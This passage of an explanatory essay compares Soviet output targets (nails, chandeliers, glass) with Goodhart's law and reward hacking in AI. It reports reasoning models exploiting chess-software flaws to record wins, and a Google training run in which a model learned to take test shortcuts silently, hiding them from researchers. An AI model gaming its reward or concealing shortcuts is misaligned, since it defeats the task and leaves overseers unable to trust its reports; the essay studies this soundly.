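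Quantity targets alone cannot explain why Soviet growth slowed so sharply after 1973, because enterprises worked to such targets both before and after that year. This weakens the case of writers who use the stories to explain why the Soviet economy fell behind. In the figures Harrison uses, output per head grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 1948 to 1964, 3.5 per cent from 1964 to 1973, and only 0.9 per cent from 1973 to 1982. Harrison attributes the mild slowing before 1973 to the end of recovery from the war, but says that this cannot account for the sharp drop afterwards. Growth weakened around the world after 1973, though much less severely than in the Soviet Union. Harrison also describes two longer-standing handicaps: each new round of investment was adding less than the last, and the country was largely cut off from foreign competition and ideas.

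Bad indicators explain low efficiency better than they explain the slowdown. Harrison cites the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, who found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world relative to investment in capital and education. Turning steel into needlessly heavy machines would produce this combination of large inputs and disappointing results. Hoarded labour, arbitrary prices and little foreign trade would too, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

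The waste was also not enough to bring the system down by itself. When Brezhnev died in 1982, most Soviet citizens lived adequately, nearly everyone had work and output was still growing, though slowly. Harrison judged that the economy had serious problems but was "not yet a hopeless case".

In a passage that Nutter and colleagues quote, Grossman traced the misreporting of output to "the logic of a command economy and a sellers' market", and to the way people behave when those above them control their rewards. He expected to find the same problems in other authoritarian organizations, and in other countries whenever buyers had to take what they could get.

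## How writers on AI use the stories, and whether the comparison holds

Writers on AI usually tell the story about nails, and sometimes a similar one about shoes. An early example, which many later posts link to, is *The Importance of Goodhart's Law* (2010), by a user called blogospheroid on LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and AI. Blogospheroid writes that the "most famous examples" of the law should be the Soviet nail factories, which made tiny nails and giant ones, but gives no source for the story and expresses no doubt about it.

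### The LessWrong post and its comments

In Blogospheroid's account, superiors want a goal, G, that is hard to put into words, so they give their subordinates a simpler target, G\*, that has correlated with G until then. A few subordinates may understand G and try to serve it. But people and organizations that pursue only G\* score better than those that try to pursue both, so they get ahead, and G\* gradually becomes a worse measure of G.

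The post is mainly about organizations, but one of the remedies it suggests is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. A commenter called FAWS made the connection to AI more directly. For someone trying to build a friendly AI, G is friendliness and G\* is whatever definition of friendliness the programmers write down. FAWS's example of a bad definition was one that leads an AI to fill the world with microscopic smiley faces.

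Another commenter, taw, reasonably doubted that optimizing for G\* must weaken its correlation with G. Suppose every lamp factory switches to 200-kilogram chandeliers. A factory that makes 40 tons then supplies 200 of them and one that makes 20 tons supplies 100, so tonnage still ranks the factories correctly. But 20 tons used to mean 2,000 ten-kilogram lamps, so tonnage is no longer a reliable guide to how well homes are lit.

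A user called Douglas_Knight wrote that the stories about tiny nails were true but not representative. Someone who had found only signs that the story was a joke asked for a source. Douglas_Knight answered that the giant nail was a joke, from *Krokodil*, and that the tiny nails resembled anecdotes heard in conversation, which could not be cited. Douglas_Knight instead offered two passages from Nove, on sheet steel, glass, paper, lorries, sofas and Khrushchev's chandeliers. Readers who got that far down the page therefore had the best-documented story, with its reference to *Pravda*, in place of the one at the top.

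Most of the argument was about how well the Soviet Union had been run. Blogospheroid had written that people laugh at such stories because their own societies are much better run than Soviet Russia. Taw replied that the Soviet Union had done about as well as the average country on measures such as output per head, life expectancy and access to clean water. Others objected that output figures count useless goods, that about half of Soviet output went to the military, and that the state had killed millions of its own people. Douglas_Knight took a middle position, arguing that the country was never rich but had grown at a reasonable rate, and that the nail stories encouraged false beliefs about its efficiency.

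Later work supports some of this. *Was Stalin Necessary?* (2026) compares growth in the Soviet Union's Russian core after 1928 with statistical estimates of how it might otherwise have grown. Actual growth was above the median estimate at every date reported, and above the 90th percentile by the mid-1930s. But the size of the gap varies widely with the method, and the result for the Soviet Union as a whole is weaker. Defence also made up a growing share of output by 1940, as the critics argued. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty*, grants that Soviet managers gamed their targets but says "that wasn't the crux of the problem". As the review interprets the book, the main problem was getting the right materials and goods to the right places.

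Neither side's evidence settles the other's question, because an economy can grow quickly while its glassworks make panes too thick.

### Nails and shoes in later writing on AI

In *Goodhart's Law*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Bloom and Nesov tell a "Soviet story" about a factory that superiors graded on the number of shoes it made. The factory soon made more shoes, but tiny ones: "Useless, but the numbers look good." They give no source, and their only hint of caution is the word "story". They then warn that a powerful AI optimizing for a good proxy of "the stuff that humans care about" would break the proxy in the same way. The story may be a distant version of the case in Kelleher's textbook, where a factory made boys' shoes, which boys could at least wear, because it got more pairs out of its leather.

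AISafety.info's *What is Goodhart's law?*, an explanation for newcomers to AI safety, gives a more careful version. Its main examples are articles written to attract clicks, teachers who teach to the test, and IBM programmers paid by the line of code. A footnote describes the nail factories as a "possibly fictional story", again without a source. Outside AI, Curated SQL repeated the nail story in April 2026 and gave a year for it, but didn't warn that it might be fictional.

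*Reward Hacking at the 1937 World's Fair*, a post about the rival Soviet and Nazi pavilions in Paris, borrows in the other direction, applying the AI research term "reward hacking" to governments that tried to look powerful by putting up impressive buildings.

### Shortcuts in a Google training run

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system satisfies its stated objective without achieving what its designers intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives an example in which researchers told advanced reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess program. Once the models inferred that they could not win within the rules, they often exploited flaws in the software running the game to make it record a win.

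Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained on a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, defines reward hacking as the problem of models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". On its blog, the company Synthesis AI distinguishes this from reward tampering, in which a system changes the reward itself or the mechanism that calculates it. Heavy chandeliers resemble reward hacking because their weight was measured accurately. *Pripiski*, the fictitious output that managers added to their reports, is closer to tampering.

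In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

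If the 26 per cent is roughly the increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. So the large drop in suspicious wording was a very misleading sign of what the model was doing. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process, such wording stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

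An example with invented scores shows why. Suppose a success earns 1 point and the task is so hard that honest attempts succeed one time in five, so an honest attempt earns 0.2 points on average. A shortcut that always passes the tests earns 1 point, or 0.5 after a penalty if the reasoning mentions it. Training therefore favours the unmentioned shortcut most and the honest attempt least.

| | Chandelier factory | Google's training run |
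|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decent lighting for homes | A model that solves tasks without shortcuts |
| Proxy | Tons of chandeliers | A score that fell if the reasoning revealed a shortcut |
| Optimizer | Managers who wanted the bonus | A training process that reinforced high-scoring behaviour |
| Result | Heavier lamps, with more copper in each | Fewer mentions of shortcuts, and a larger share taken silently |

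Anybody could see that a chandelier was too heavy, but in the Google run, training damaged the evidence that researchers would have used to notice the problem. This makes the Google case more like the false reporting that Grossman described.

### Which kind of Goodhart's law fits a target in tons

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes at least four ways a proxy can fail. All four can be applied to the lamp factories, though some fit better than others.

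**Regressional** failure happens because a proxy never matches the goal perfectly. AISafety.info gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which gives the team some very tall people who play worse than slightly shorter ones. Suppose one factory makes 2,000 chandeliers of 10 kilograms and another makes 1,500 of 16 kilograms. A planner who rewards tonnage will favor the second factory, with 24 tons against 20, even though it supplies 500 fewer lamps. Neither manager has cheated or changed anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, because the planner can use statistics to work out how far to discount a high score.

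**Extremal** failure happens when optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone had observed the correlation. If all chandeliers weigh between 8 and 12 kilograms, a factory needs about 1,670 to 2,500 of them to reach 20 tons, but at 200 kilograms apiece it needs only 100. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure can come with little warning, since weak optimization may never leave the safe range. The cartoon's single giant nail is a pure example.

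**Causal** failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. AISafety.info's example is a farmer who fills the rain gauge to help the crops. Before the target, a factory's tonnage and the number of homes it lit rose together because both depended on how many lamps it made. Adding copper to each lamp raises the tonnage without lighting more homes. Causal failure best describes what physically went wrong with the chandeliers, and it also applies to steel sheet and glass.

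**Adversarial** failure requires another party with different aims, who knows the measure and acts to make it misleading, as when students cheat because employers look at grades. Soviet managers also fit this description, since they wanted the bonus and knew how their superiors calculated it. The adversarial variant explains why they chose the heavier lamp, while the causal variant explains why that choice did no good.

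*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and argues that, when a proxy omits features that matter, optimization can give up arbitrarily large amounts of those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. The invented chandelier figures, with 4 fixed hours per lamp and 0.05 hours per kilogram, behave in this way:

| Change in weight | Kilograms per hour | Lamps per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 400 kg | up 17% | down 42% |
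| 400 to 800 kg | up 9% | down 45% |
| 800 to 1,600 kg | up 5% | down 48% |

Each time the factory doubles the weight of its lamps, it gains less tonnage than the time before, and the number of lamps its customers get falls by nearly half. A manager who cared only about tonnage would still keep doubling the weight.

### What factories and training runs have in common

The comparison works best for rules and scores. A target in tons did not measure whether a lamp was pleasant or used copper sparingly, just as a score based on software tests does not measure whether a program works in cases that nobody tested. In both, someone applies steady pressure to raise the number. Mou, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that regulations and reward functions are similar in structure because both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but leave part of the intention unstated. They built 72 simulated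 social settings, called SocioHack, to study whether models that learned to exploit rewards through reinforcement learning also look for loopholes in a society's rules. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, quotes their description of models searching "the gap between technical compliance and institutional intent", the same gap that managers exploited when they made heavy chandeliers.

Soviet planning and AI are also alike in that fixes can cause new problems. The Soviet government replaced targets in tons with targets in square metres, and glassworks made panes that broke more easily. Google's penalty was unintended, but it would have been a natural fix for shortcuts, and it made them harder to see. A commenter on the LessWrong post extended the joke in the same way, adding the solid-gold nail factory as a third act.

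Repairs sometimes work. Counting soap by its fatty acid removed the reward for adding filler. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers can also rerun a small training experiment with one change and compare the results, as Google did. Soviet planners had to try a new indicator on a whole industry, over years, while prices and ministers changed.

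### Where the comparison is weaker

Explaining reward hacking with the chandelier story can be misleading. The Soviet managers in the story knew what a chandelier was for, but ignored that purpose because they wanted bonuses and no trouble with the ministry. A training process makes behaviour that scored well more likely, without having any such motives.

Blogospheroid's argument about who gets ahead partly answers this. Ministries that promote directors who fulfil the plan and dismiss those who don't are also selecting by score, and they will end up with factories that make heavy lamps even if no director decides to cheat. The chess models weaken the contrast from the other side, because they turned to the software only after inferring that they would lose a fair game, so they had evidently understood what a fair game was.

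But the reply does not show that a trained model keeps seeking a score as a manager keeps seeking a bonus. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong discussion from August 2026, one participant argued that everyday experience counts against this, because a model that always chased reward would be less trustworthy and much more annoying to use, and would waste enormous effort on tricks that worked only in training. Another participant thought this gave personal experience too much weight. The Soviet stories can't settle the matter, because they support the claim that a bad score encourages bad behaviour while it is in force but provide little evidence of what a model will do once nobody is scoring it.

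Soviet officials often knew about such distortions, which also weakens the comparison. They put up with them because tons were easy to add up and because regional councils and ministries looked good too when their factories beat the plan. In popular versions, Moscow sets a target and is surprised to discover the nails. AI writers generally tell the story as a warning about surprises, but the chandeliers are a poor example of one, because by 1959 they were familiar enough to get a laugh from the Central Committee.

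Yet AI developers are not always surprised either. NIST says researchers have "long known" that AI systems exploit loopholes, but developers still train models on test results and human approval because they have no direct measure of good work. On this reading, the Soviet cases are more useful than the popular versions suggest, because they show a flaw lasting for decades after the people involved had noticed it.

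Factories also worked within limits. *Optimizing things in the USSR* explains that central planners used balance sheets to specify how much of each input a factory would receive and how much it should produce. Factories also had quality standards and inspectors, and could cast only what their equipment allowed. One might therefore expect a computer system with none of these limits to go much further than any manager did.

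AI systems have restrictions of their own, though. The chess models were bound by the rules of chess, and got round them through the software. Limits still prevent the extremes in both settings, and some AI researchers would impose one on purpose. A quantilizer, for example, chooses at random from the best few per cent of ordinary options instead of taking the very best one. A manager who picked at random from the heaviest tenth of the chandeliers already in production might end up making 15-kilogram lamps, but not 200-kilogram ones. Production would still be distorted, but by an amount that customers could tolerate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a limit on optimization for a related reason: nobody can tell in advance when further optimizing the proxy will start to do harm.

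### Whether a doubtful story matters

The case for worrying about proxies in AI rests on the mathematics and on observed behaviour such as Google's training run, so it would be just as strong if the Soviet nail story were false. In that sense AISafety.info does no harm by including the story in a footnote, since it warns readers that the story may be invented and uses better examples in the main text.

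Telling the giant nail story as fact is riskier, because a reader who looks it up will find a cartoon and may reasonably wonder what else the writer didn't check. The story also gives the wrong idea of what to look for. Any supervisor would notice a giant nail at once, but an AI system's failure is harder to catch when it resembles the machine frames Khrushchev complained about, which still worked and were only twice as heavy as they needed to be.

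There is little reason to take the risk when the window glass is as quick to explain and has a government decree behind it.
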